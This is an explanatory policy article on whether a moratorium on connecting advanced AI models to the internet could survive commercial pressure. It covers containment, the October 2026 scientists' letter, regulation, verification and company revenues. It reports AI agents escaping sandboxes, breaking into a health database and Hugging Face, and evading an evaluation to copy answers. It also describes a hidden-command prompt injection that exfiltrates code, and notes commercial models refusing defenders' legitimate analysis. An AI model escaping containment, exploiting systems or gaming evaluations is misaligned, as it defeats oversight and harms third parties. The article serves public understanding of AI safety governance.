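# Could a moratorium on connecting advanced AI to the internet hold against commercial pressure?

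## What it means to keep an AI system off the internet

A moratorium on connecting advanced AI to the internet would bar the most capable AI models from live websites and online services until a stated date or until a stated condition is met. A government could impose one by law, several companies could agree on one, or a single company could adopt one for itself. Any of these would cut into an established business, because ChatGPT and its competitors search the web for their users, and newer products also log in to accounts, fill in forms and operate apps.

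In October 2026, more than 400 scientists asked developers to disconnect cyber-capable models, meaning those able to find and exploit weaknesses in software, from the internet by default, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. That autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models of their time), removed live internet access from part of their own work but kept selling products that depend on it.

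Whether such a halt could last depends partly on what people mean by disconnecting an AI system, which is less obvious than it sounds.

### Agents, containment and air gaps

A language model only takes in text and produces text, so any internet connection belongs to the software around it. The model produces a command, such as an instruction to open a web page. A program runs that command on some computer and returns the result as more text, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. A system that carries out a task in many steps like this, using tools such as a browser or a code environment, is called an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their direct effects on the systems they connect to. Keeping an agent off the internet therefore means restricting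 the network access of the computer where its commands run.

Engineers use "containment" to mean technical limits on what an AI system can reach or change, whatever it tries to do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists the usual parts as a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), restrictions on files, and rules about what traffic may leave the machine. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reported that OpenAI's own standard requires the boundary to hold even when an agent makes sustained and sophisticated attempts to get through. Containment differs from an instruction or a permission. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the sandbox setting determines what the agent can technically do, and a separate approval policy determines when it must stop and ask a person, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A user can switch off the approval prompts without changing the sandbox.

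An air gap is the strictest form of containment. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* uses the term in its older sense, for a computer with no physical or wireless link to any other. People have to move data to or from it on something like a USB drive. The term has since broadened, and IBM's *What is an air gap?* also includes logical and cloud-based gaps, which use technical barriers to separate systems. It rates physical gaps as the safest but much harder to keep up to date.

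Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler has argued that physically separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving the research teams into them, in Iowa or wherever else they are, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Developers instead use software to restrict access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to run cybersecurity tests in a sandbox with no internet access except a connection to the model, which runs in a data centre elsewhere. OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside links, TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reported. A model the industry calls "air-gapped" is therefore usually behind a software barrier, whose effectiveness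 depends on how it is configured. The scientists describe air-gapping as "disconnecting from the internet", quoted in Karadeglija's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026), which could mean either physical or software separation.

*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, recommends running AI on isolated networks for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure, mainly to stop secrets leaking to cloud providers. This requires having the model's files on the premises, which is simplest with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and connect to the internet. Bengio and colleagues describe the release of weights as irreversible and the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove, so a developer who has published a model cannot later take it offline.

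### Four stages at which a model can be connected

A model can have internet access during training and testing, while the company's staff use it, and once customers buy it.

Much of the relevant training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly, software scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. For example, a model might practise finding the cheapest flight between two cities. If it practises on real airline sites, it is online during training. According to IANS, OpenAI accepts that a live connection helps to teach web skills, but adds that it also gives a capable agent with the wrong aims a way to affect systems outside the company's control.

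Internal testing comes next, though it overlaps with training. A tester might give the model a hundred obscure questions, let it search the web, and count the right answers. Cybersecurity tests are riskier because the tester removes safeguards and asks the model to break into a mock target to see what it can do. Anthropic runs these without internet access by default, with exceptions for tests that need it.

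Policy researchers call staff use of an AI system internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. For example, an engineer might ask the newest model to fix a fault in the company's code and look up the relevant manual online. Kwon and Casper point out that staff often work with versions that have fewer restrictions than the public ones and more access to company systems. It is unclear whether a rule about "deployment" would cover these versions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that in most of the cases it reviewed, "deploy" could be read to cover more than public release.

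Sale to customers is the stage everyone sees: somebody asks a chatbot whether it will rain tomorrow, and the chatbot checks.

A restriction can cover some stages of an AI system's development and use but not others. OpenAI's autumn 2026 cut-off applies to training and most testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, and Anthropic's applies to internal testing, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. A restriction that doesn't affect customers takes no product off the market, so it ought to be easier to keep than one that affects them.

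### Five degrees of connection

Connection also comes in degrees. Suppose someone asks an agent to plan a weekend in Lisbon.

With no connection, the agent can draft a packing list and an itinerary from what the model learned in training, but it cannot check whether a museum is open on Sunday. Codex works this way by default when it runs on OpenAI's servers, although the setup scripts that run before the agent starts have full internet access. An offline environment can have other small openings. The programmer Simon Willison found that ChatGPT's code environment blocked ordinary requests to the internet but let the agent download software packages through a route that OpenAI controls (Willison, 2026, *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment*).

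An offline web is a stored or simulated copy of websites that a model can search without touching the real ones. The Lisbon agent can now read the museum's page, but the opening hours may be last spring's. OpenAI sells this to organisations with strict data rules. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* states that the store may lack a given page, that pages behind a login may be incomplete, and that the company promises no schedule for refreshing any particular address. Stored pages can still contain malicious instructions.

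A list of approved sites allows live access to some addresses, such as a railway's and a museum's, and blocks all others. GitHub, the code-hosting company, puts its Copilot coding agent behind a firewall with a recommended list of approved sites. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a ready-made list for Codex of about seventy addresses that programmers commonly need. That list includes GitHub's site, where anyone can post, so approving a site does not mean approving everything on it.

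An agent with read-only web access can see tonight's hotel prices but cannot book a room. Web software labels each request with a method. GET fetches a page, while POST usually submits something, such as an order. Codex users can restrict the agent to GET and two similar methods, which blocks POST. In an example from OpenAI, an attacker hides a command in a bug report, and the agent reads the report and runs the command, which uses POST to send private code to the attacker's server. Blocking POST stops that theft, but a GET request can still carry a short piece of stolen text in the address it asks for.

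An agent with full use of websites can log in to a hotel's site, enter a card number and book a room. OpenAI's Dots, which browse and operate apps on a user's behalf, are agents of this kind.

An agent has live internet access if it can reach real sites as they are now, whether it can use them fully, only read them, or visit only those on an approved list. An agent limited to an offline version of the web does not have live access.

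### What it means for a restriction to hold

A restriction holds if it binds the systems it covers until someone meets its exit condition, which is whatever people must show or do before the restriction ends. A restriction can therefore end without having failed. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers, among others, to security and related work, and set each team "strict exit criteria" to meet before it could return to its old job. By early summer most teams had met them, and the restriction on those teams had served its purpose.

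Such criteria are much harder to write for AI safety in general than for a team with a list of repairs. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support. The text, reproduced in the AI Safety Newsletter, does not specify who would judge when either condition has been met. OpenAI plans to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget noted that the company did not describe what those safeguards would look like. When conditions are this loose, outsiders will have trouble telling whether a company has met them or has just grown tired of waiting.

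The other two endings are failures. Exemptions can wear away a restriction while it stays formally in force. Product settings show how this could happen, though nobody meant them as a moratorium. GitHub's Copilot coding agent has limited internet access by default. Since July 2025, when GitHub published *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025), customers have been able to add to the list of allowed sites or disable the firewall entirely. The default remains, but the number of agents it restricts depends on how many customers have changed it. Secret breaches also weaken a rule, perhaps without anyone noticing.

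Some exemptions are planned, however. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a long moratorium on advanced AI in which the list of permitted activities is supposed to grow as understanding improves. A moratorium erodes when exemptions are a response to complaints about cost rather than to new evidence about safety. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because the company that asks for an exemption often also supplies the evidence.

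The people who imposed the restriction can also abandon it before the condition for lifting it is met, by repealing the law or announcing that circumstances have changed, and the date they do so is easy to identify.

### Four questions to ask of any restriction

The same four questions apply to a chatbot, a power plant and a biology laboratory.

The burden of compliance can fall on whoever makes the decision or on other people. OpenAI has written that meeting higher security standards in its research environments "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", so the company that made the decision also bore the delay. In other cases a regulator decides and customers or employees bear the inconvenience, and they may then try to get around the rule.

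Keeping an AI system offline gives up much less if a substitute preserves most of the benefit of internet access. For some purposes an offline web is better than the real one. *FutureSim* (2026) tests how well agents forecast events using a dated archive of news articles, opened only up to the simulated day, because a live search would reveal the answers. OpenAI likewise considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most testing. It is more cautious about its customers, saying that offline search suits stable research but that people who need the latest information should use live search if they can. An agent also can't book a hotel room through an offline copy of the hotel's website.

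Whether anyone can detect and punish a breach depends heavily on the stage. Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot on sale fetches today's news. Kwon and Casper observe that products on the market produce a steady flow of evidence, from user reports to press coverage, while internal use produces only what the company chooses to disclose. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where American regulators keep inspectors on site. California's SB 53, one of the laws they compared, requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers, but it has no independent means of verification. Outsiders therefore have the most difficulty checking the stages at which companies have been most willing to disconnect their systems.

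Whether a moratorium holds also depends on whether it covers every rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers two governments deciding whether to pause AI development. A government that pauses alone is exposed to the other's progress. Both gain if both pause, but the agreement lasts only while each would still have time to respond to a secret advance by the other, and that time shrinks as computing power grows during the pause. The parallel with companies is loose, since they risk losing customers rather than national security, but Adler similarly questioned whether the safety gained from an air gap would justify the burden for a company that acted alone. Even an agreement among all the frontier developers would leave out the users of open-weight models, which Bengio and colleagues estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

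A restriction that covers nearly everyone when it begins could cover much less a few years later, even if no one breaks it. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly and that researchers keep publishing better ways to train models on scattered hardware. Restraint might then remain possible only with great economic or political sacrifices.

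## The October 2026 letter and who could enforce it

On 13 October 2026 a group of academics published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They were responding to a run of incidents that year in which AI models under test got out of weak sandboxes and broke into other organisations' systems. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said that he and the other drafters had first talked to people in both AI and security, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. The signatories come from both fields. They include Dan Boneh, a Stanford cryptographer, Ron Deibert of the Citizen Lab, which investigates digital surveillance, and machine-learning researchers such as Jeff Clune and Yarin Gal. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much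 of the founding work on deep learning.

Press counts of the signatories differ because the list kept growing. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* gave more than 200 names, CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* around 400 from 34 countries, and dpa-AFX 463. InfoCom counted 499 by 19 October. Most signatories work at universities and research institutes, not at the companies that would have to disconnect their AI.

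They recommend that organisations "developing, deploying, and testing" cyber-capable models immediately adopt "high-assurance" containment (security engineers' term for systems whose builders can give strong evidence that they will hold) and "initially default to airgapping". They also call on governments and experts to set up an international body to standardise containment methods that, unlike an air gap, allow internet access. Developers would have to report containment failures to that body, which would record them and eventually make them public.

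### What the scientists did and did not ask for

NDTV's report first describes the letter as a call to cut models off from the internet "during testing", then gives the wider wording further down. If the letter covered only testing, OpenAI and Anthropic would already have met most of its request with their own cut-offs. But it also covers deployment, which on an ordinary reading includes staff use and sale to customers, and the two companies have hardly begun to cut off internet access in those settings.

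Other reports stretched the request. CNA applied it to "frontier AI models" in general and added an argument, not in the letter, that voluntary commitments are not enough. Landymore (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, wrote that systems should stay offline "until they're proven safe". The scientists' condition was instead that shared standards for connecting models exist. Unlike a proof of safety, a standard can accept some remaining risk.

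The letter also leaves "cyber-capable" undefined. A company that wanted to comply cheaply could apply the word only to special test versions with the safeguards removed. A strict regulator could apply it to any general-purpose model that is good at finding flaws in software, which by 2026 includes the flagship products. The text gives some support to the narrower reading, because it discusses how much freedom "all internet-connected AI models" should have, which implies that connected models will continue to exist. It proposes limits on those models instead of a ban, with what each model may do depending on how well its developers can predict that it won't cause a security failure.

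An organisation can also depart from a default if it has a good reason, and "initially" implies that the restriction is temporary. The second recommendation would make no sense under a permanent ban, since its purpose is to work out how to reconnect models safely.

The exit condition is still weak. The scientists give no date, no test that a containment system must pass, and no account of who decides before the international body exists. Until that body is founded and publishes something, each company judges for itself when "initially" is over. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* estimates that making computer security good enough for robust containment will probably take years. Companies would have to keep up an expensive default for all that time.

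### Replies from scientists, companies and governments

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA reported that he attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures and does not see them as evidence of existential risk. The scientists partly agree, writing that the incidents can be seen as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", but they also see a problem in the models, whose behaviour nobody can yet predict well.

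How long a restriction needs to last depends on who is right about the cause. If the cause is careless engineering, a company can repair its sandboxes and reconnect within months. If it is unpredictable models, the restriction has to wait for progress in alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend), and nobody has a timetable for that. The incidents fit both accounts. According to an article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, OpenAI's models got online by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, while Anthropic's had a connection that an outside testing firm should not have given them. Better procedures would have prevented Anthropic's case but might not have prevented OpenAI's, because even a careful engineer can't close a hole that no one has found. Running the models on computers with no link to the internet would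 have prevented both.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who signed the letter, considers sharing information about incidents the key proposal. He compared it to independent investigation of air accidents in an interview with Australia's ABC, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*. The comparison has some merit, because airlines have less to fear from reporting when investigators don't assign blame. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation explained in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that investigators working under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, try only to establish what happened and stop it happening again. But this system took decades to build. Governments agreed some of the first international rules in 1919, and the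 UN body dates from 1947.

A plane crash is also hard to hide, whereas the evidence of an AI model's escape may be in the developer's own records. The Straits Times' *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight* describes an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian health database in June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian authorities on 10 September. A reporting duty could have made OpenAI tell the authorities sooner after the discovery, but it would not have sped up the discovery itself.

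Industry leaders have been more receptive to the international body than to disconnection. The day after the letter came out, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told a conference in Dublin that a standards body would eventually be necessary, but that it would have to be "nimble" so as not to stifle innovation. He wants a certification process that keeps pace with the technology. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the same audience that new AI safety laws were urgent and that the industry should get over its "allergy" to regulation. According to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*, neither man was responding directly to the scientists, and neither mentioned taking models offline. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* had already proposed a different remedy, urging companies and public services to use AI to fix their own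 weaknesses before attackers find them.

Canada has come closest of any government to the second recommendation. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had talked to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" to evaluate models, Karadeglija reported. The idea also includes incident reporting and rules on the release of models, according to BetaKit. Australia plans to legislate AI standards in 2027. A few days before the letter appeared, Henna Virkkunen, who runs technology policy at the European Commission, said the EU's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI.

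### Which laws could force a company to disconnect

The letter has no legal force, so only a government could compel companies to comply. NDTV reported that no American federal law specifically governs these models and that the Trump administration opposes any binding rules that might hinder innovation in the competition with China. In September the administration obtained a voluntary agreement, which Landymore calls the "Accord on Super Intelligence". Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed, and CNA lists Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia as the other participants. The agreement has no formal enforcement mechanism, so the White House could not use it to make any of these companies isolate a model.

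Washington can still act forcefully against particular companies. In *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, a group of executives and technical specialists asked the commerce secretary and the national cyber director to lift "export control directives" on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding flaws in software. The administration also barred American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing, a block it lifted on 11 October. These measures determine who may use or examine a model, not whether the computer running it is connected to the internet. The block on the British institute even kept out one of the few bodies able to check a developer's work.

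The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic rests on the agency's long-standing power over unfair and deceptive business practices. No FTC rule requires an air gap. But if a company promised customers that it tested models offline and then did not, the agency could treat the promise as deceptive. The agency also often settles cases through orders that require a company to run a security programme for many years, and such an order could in principle include network isolation. It would bind only the company that signed it, and only after investigators had built a case.

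California has gone further. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from their own staff's use of their models, and how they protect unreleased model weights. The law does not require network isolation, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. A company that wrote its cut-off into its framework would therefore be legally required to follow it.

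A developer could easily escape that duty, because SB 53 lets it change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So the law could make a company announce and explain the end of its cut-off, which has some value, but could not make the company keep it.

SB 53's incident-reporting duty is also narrower than the one the scientists want. It covers cases where a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that points to a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model broke into a software company during a test and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It doesn't require isolation either.

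The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The accompanying code of practice, which companies may sign to show compliance, treats a model that tries to copy itself out of its developer's systems as a kind of insider threat and includes sandboxing among the countermeasures. Neither the Act nor the code requires an air gap. But if the Commission finds a serious systemic risk, it can ask a developer to take particular measures to reduce it, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing. A lawyer could argue that these powers allow the Commission to order a developer to disconnect a model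 from the internet.

Such an order is unlikely in the near future for two reasons. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so its reach over the stage at which the models escaped is uncertain. Virkkunen's confidence in the existing rules also does not suggest that the Commission is looking for new ways to use them. SBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their incidents, a much milder step than an order.

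### Checking a disconnection from outside

If a government required cyber-capable models to stay offline, someone would have to check whether companies obeyed. Most plans for policing advanced AI start with chips because they are physical objects that can be tracked. A few firms make the advanced ones, so sales records give a rough idea of who owns how many. A cluster big enough to train a frontier model draws as much electricity as a town, and its buildings and cooling equipment show up in satellite photographs. An inspector who counts 100,000 chips can be fairly sure that most of them will still be there a few days later.

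Where a company isolates its models by software, an engineer can connect them to the internet by changing a setting and disconnect them an hour later. Finding a cable would not be enough to establish a violation, because a data centre that serves customers has to be online, and the same building may hold one model in training and another on sale. An inspector would need to know which programs on which machines could reach the internet at every moment since the last visit, and the developer holds the records that would show this.

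The connection may not run through the developer's own computers. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had internet access during security tests because of a "misunderstanding" with the outside firm running them. An inspector at Anthropic's data centres could have found nothing wrong.

Developers have had trouble seeing these things themselves. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring systems were not active when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. The Straits Times quoted Qasim Mithani, who runs the security company depthfirst, as noting that those systems could have flagged the agents' behaviour more than a day before the break-in. If a developer with access to every log can miss an escape, an outsider reading a quarterly report has little chance of spotting one. Victims have some evidence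 of their own, since a website records the requests it receives, but its owner would struggle to tell a model in a forbidden test from a customer's agent looking up a train time.

A physical air gap would be much easier to inspect. Someone could trace the cables, seal the ports and keep a register of every drive that staff carried in or out. OpenAI considers this unfeasible for now. A compromise would be to send all traffic from a testing cluster through one gateway whose logs the company could not alter, and let an inspector read them. The companies would have to agree to this, and the logs would contain a lot about unreleased products. Failing that, employees are probably the best detectors, because engineers know when somebody has opened a connection. The whistleblower protections in SB 53 may matter more here than its paperwork requirements.

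### Models that anyone can download

None of this applies to an open-weight model, which its developer cannot take offline after publication. A regulator can place duties on the developer before publication, as the EU does. The EU's exemptions for open models do not cover those with systemic risk.

The behaviour that worried the scientists also occurs outside closed models. InfoCom mentions that Kimi K3 got around a sandbox during an evaluation and copied the answers from GitHub. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publishes the weights of its leading models.

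One proposal for closing the gap dates from 2023, when a group of Chinese and Western scientists recommended mandatory registration for the creation, sale or use of any model above a certain level of capability, "including open-source copies" (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*). Registration might work for companies that rent out large numbers of chips, since they know their customers, but it would do little about someone who secretly runs a copy on private hardware.

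Defenders also have reasons to want these models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked every question because it looked like a request for help with hacking. Allens (2026), an Australian law firm, recounts that the company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. A rule strict enough to take such models out of circulation would have left Hugging Face without that tool.

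Open-weight models limit the value of an air gap at the leading companies, but they don't make it pointless. Keeping a closed model offline gains time only until open models catch up, which Bengio and colleagues estimate takes a year at most. The delay is useful if hospitals, banks and software firms spend it repairing their systems, as OpenAI hopes in its call for collective defence. But under a three-year moratorium, users of the closed models would spend most of that time watching people do with free models what the law forbade with better ones, and they would probably lose patience before it ended.

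### Whether a treaty could be trusted

The scientists want an international body, and lawyers have begun to argue for international rules. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, urge rapid legal efforts to regulate AI across borders. The usual objection is that no country could trust the others to obey. Each government would gain by secretly carrying on while its rivals paused. Because it cannot see inside their data centres, it will suspect them of cheating, which gives it a strong reason to cheat first. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention offers some support for this objection. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for nearly two decades, and the convention provided no inspectors who might have found it. The Straits Times lists competition between the United States and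 China, and disagreement about which safety problems matter most, as the main obstacles to an aviation-style regime for AI.

People who have drafted agreements accept the premise and try to design around it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft in November 2025 that relies on counting chips. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities that inspectors monitor. Governments would not have to trust one another, because a sizable secret project would need chips that were missing from the count. Each side would also have to discover a breach early enough to respond, the condition set out in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

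This works reasonably well for a pause in training, but less well for a ban on connection, which leaves the chips where they are and changes only what they can reach. A country could pass every chip count while its models browsed the internet freely. Inspectors already stationed in a monitored facility could examine its network too, but then the modest rule about internet access would depend on the far more ambitious one about chips.

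However, a country would gain much less from secretly breaking a ban on connection than from a secret training run. Where an offline copy of the web is good enough for training, the advantage may be too small to justify the risk of discovery, and an agreement that few parties want to break needs less policing. This argument does not apply to products on sale.

Governments have so far not tried either version. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and others called for "clear and verifiable red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, with a binding treaty as a possible later step (Jackson, 2025, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*). Altman and Amodei did not sign, though they had backed an earlier statement that only urged governments to make AI risk a global priority. Hinton and Bengio signed, and in October 2026 they were still asking for an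 international body to be set up. The Future of Life Institute had called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* judged that the call had no effect on the industry's pace.

Some of the people who would have to pause say they lack the means. In July 2026, more than 1,250 researchers and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. ACS, the Australian computing society, quotes the statement's warning that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier deliberately. The signatories wanted governments to have the option of buying time and asked for help building it.

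## What internet access is worth to an AI company

Anthropic's revenue between July and September 2026 was $16.96bn, more than twelve times what it had been a year earlier. The company published the figure on 2 November in an amended S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) examines the accounts in detail. OpenAI is still private and discloses less. It told investors that its revenue for the same quarter was $10bn, nearly three times the figure a year earlier (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, The Straits Times, 2026). The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so these figures are not exactly comparable.

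It is harder to say how much of this money depends on connected models. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor research firm Sacra, attributes 79% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to usage-based payments and 21% to subscriptions. The 79% can include revenue both from agents running on the open web and from tasks such as summarising contracts.

### Products that need a connection

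If a model were taken offline, people could still send requests to the data centre and get answers, but the model could reach nothing else while producing them. A law firm could upload a contract and get a summary, and a retailer could have the model sort a thousand complaints by topic.

A moratorium would damage search most visibly. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, and most pay nothing, so OpenAI would lose users' attention before it lost much money. But OpenAI has begun testing adverts in its free and cheapest versions, so losing that attention would increasingly reduce its revenue. People who wanted today's news could switch to Google, which can put its Gemini models into its search engine. Shopping agents would stop working.

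Coding brings in more money from each user. In June, PitchBook (2026) put the recurring revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at $2.5bn a year and its share of the corporate coding market at 54%. Revenue is probably far higher by now. A coding agent mostly reads files, edits them and runs tests, none of which requires the open web, but it also downloads software packages and looks things up in manuals. A short list of approved sites covers most of these downloads and lookups, but a strict air gap would block them.

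Claude Code also often runs on the customer's own computer. If Anthropic switched off search and browsing on its own servers, a customer's agent could still run commands on an office laptop with an ordinary internet connection. To keep those agents offline, Anthropic would have to forbid customers to connect them and then find out who disobeyed. A ban that covered only the developer's own machines would therefore cost little but leave many agents online, while extending it to customers would hurt the fastest-growing part of the business.

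Agents matter so much commercially because developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, so a short exchange of 2,000 tokens in and 500 out costs less than two cents. An agent that reads two million tokens over an afternoon and writes 100,000 costs $10, and some people run agents day and night. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reported that Anthropic stopped letting customers run outside agent tools on a flat $20 monthly subscription because usage was so heavy. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributed the company's revenue to more customers using more agents to complete more steps.

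OpenAI credits the same kind of product with its recovery from a poor start to 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, pointed to a new model and to ChatGPT Work, an agent that researches questions and works with a customer's connected apps and files (Exame, *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman*, 2026). Business customers now bring in most of OpenAI's revenue, and more than 2 million businesses use its products.

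Office work outside programming is a smaller market so far. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each Claude Enterprise user who does not code, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Sacra sees the most room for growth in finance, law and healthcare administration. The work it describes there, such as collecting company data and updating business systems, usually involves outside sources. A ban would reduce future sales of these products more than present sales.

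### Sales that would survive

Some customers prefer AI systems with no internet connection. Viggh and Tsagaratos cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT as one reason. Microsoft has run an OpenAI model for American intelligence agencies on a cloud with no link to the internet, and Google sells its Gemini models on hardware that customers can keep entirely offline.

The Pentagon's AI contracts are small compared with Anthropic's revenue. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200m each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184m a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the whole contract would be worth a little over one day's sales. The federal government is also an unreliable customer for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that it had blacklisted the company twice by June 2026. Frontier developers also compete with open-weight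 models in the government market.

Text work for ordinary businesses would also survive a ban, and it is a much larger business. Nobody outside the companies can say how large, but the possible losses are big even on cautious assumptions. If a ban that reached customers cost Anthropic 10% of its third-quarter revenue, the company would lose $1.7bn every three months. At 25%, it would lose $4.2bn.

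### Bills that fall due either way

If Anthropic lost sales, it would save less in costs than most companies would, because it has agreed to buy computing power years ahead. In an amendment of 10 November it disclosed $900.9bn of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7bn falls due in the year to September 2027. Four quarters of revenue at the latest quarter's level would total $67.8bn, less than the amount due.

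Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that its income varies with use while its infrastructure costs are largely fixed. A ban on connected agents would therefore leave it paying for idle machines.

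Fixed costs make a long ban expensive, but they would not force Anthropic to break a short one. In the third quarter of 2026 the company had too little computing power and spent $5bn on short-term supply at well above its usual rates. Losing some customers that quarter would have saved it some of that money. It also had about $146.6bn in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could afford several bad quarters.

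### Training on live websites

Access to the live web is worth much less during training, at least by OpenAI's account. The company says models on its offline web "can still learn to browse, search, and use applications", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). If that is right, a live connection during training adds only the benefit of practising on real sites rather than copies.

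Training agents on the live web probably has some advantage over training them on copies of websites. Real websites change their layout, demand a login, show a cookie notice over the button, or block visitors that look like software. A developer can build some of this into a copy but will always be a little behind. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026), citing TechCrunch, noted that nobody yet knows how well offline training works compared with training on the real web. If agents trained offline were noticeably clumsier at booking flights, their developer would lose sales within months.

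A developer can keep a model offline during training and still collect text to train it on, because ordinary crawling programs fetch and store web pages for the model to see later. The developer has to keep refreshing the stored pages and building new practice sites, which takes engineers and money, but customers don't notice this cost.

### Staff who work with AI agents

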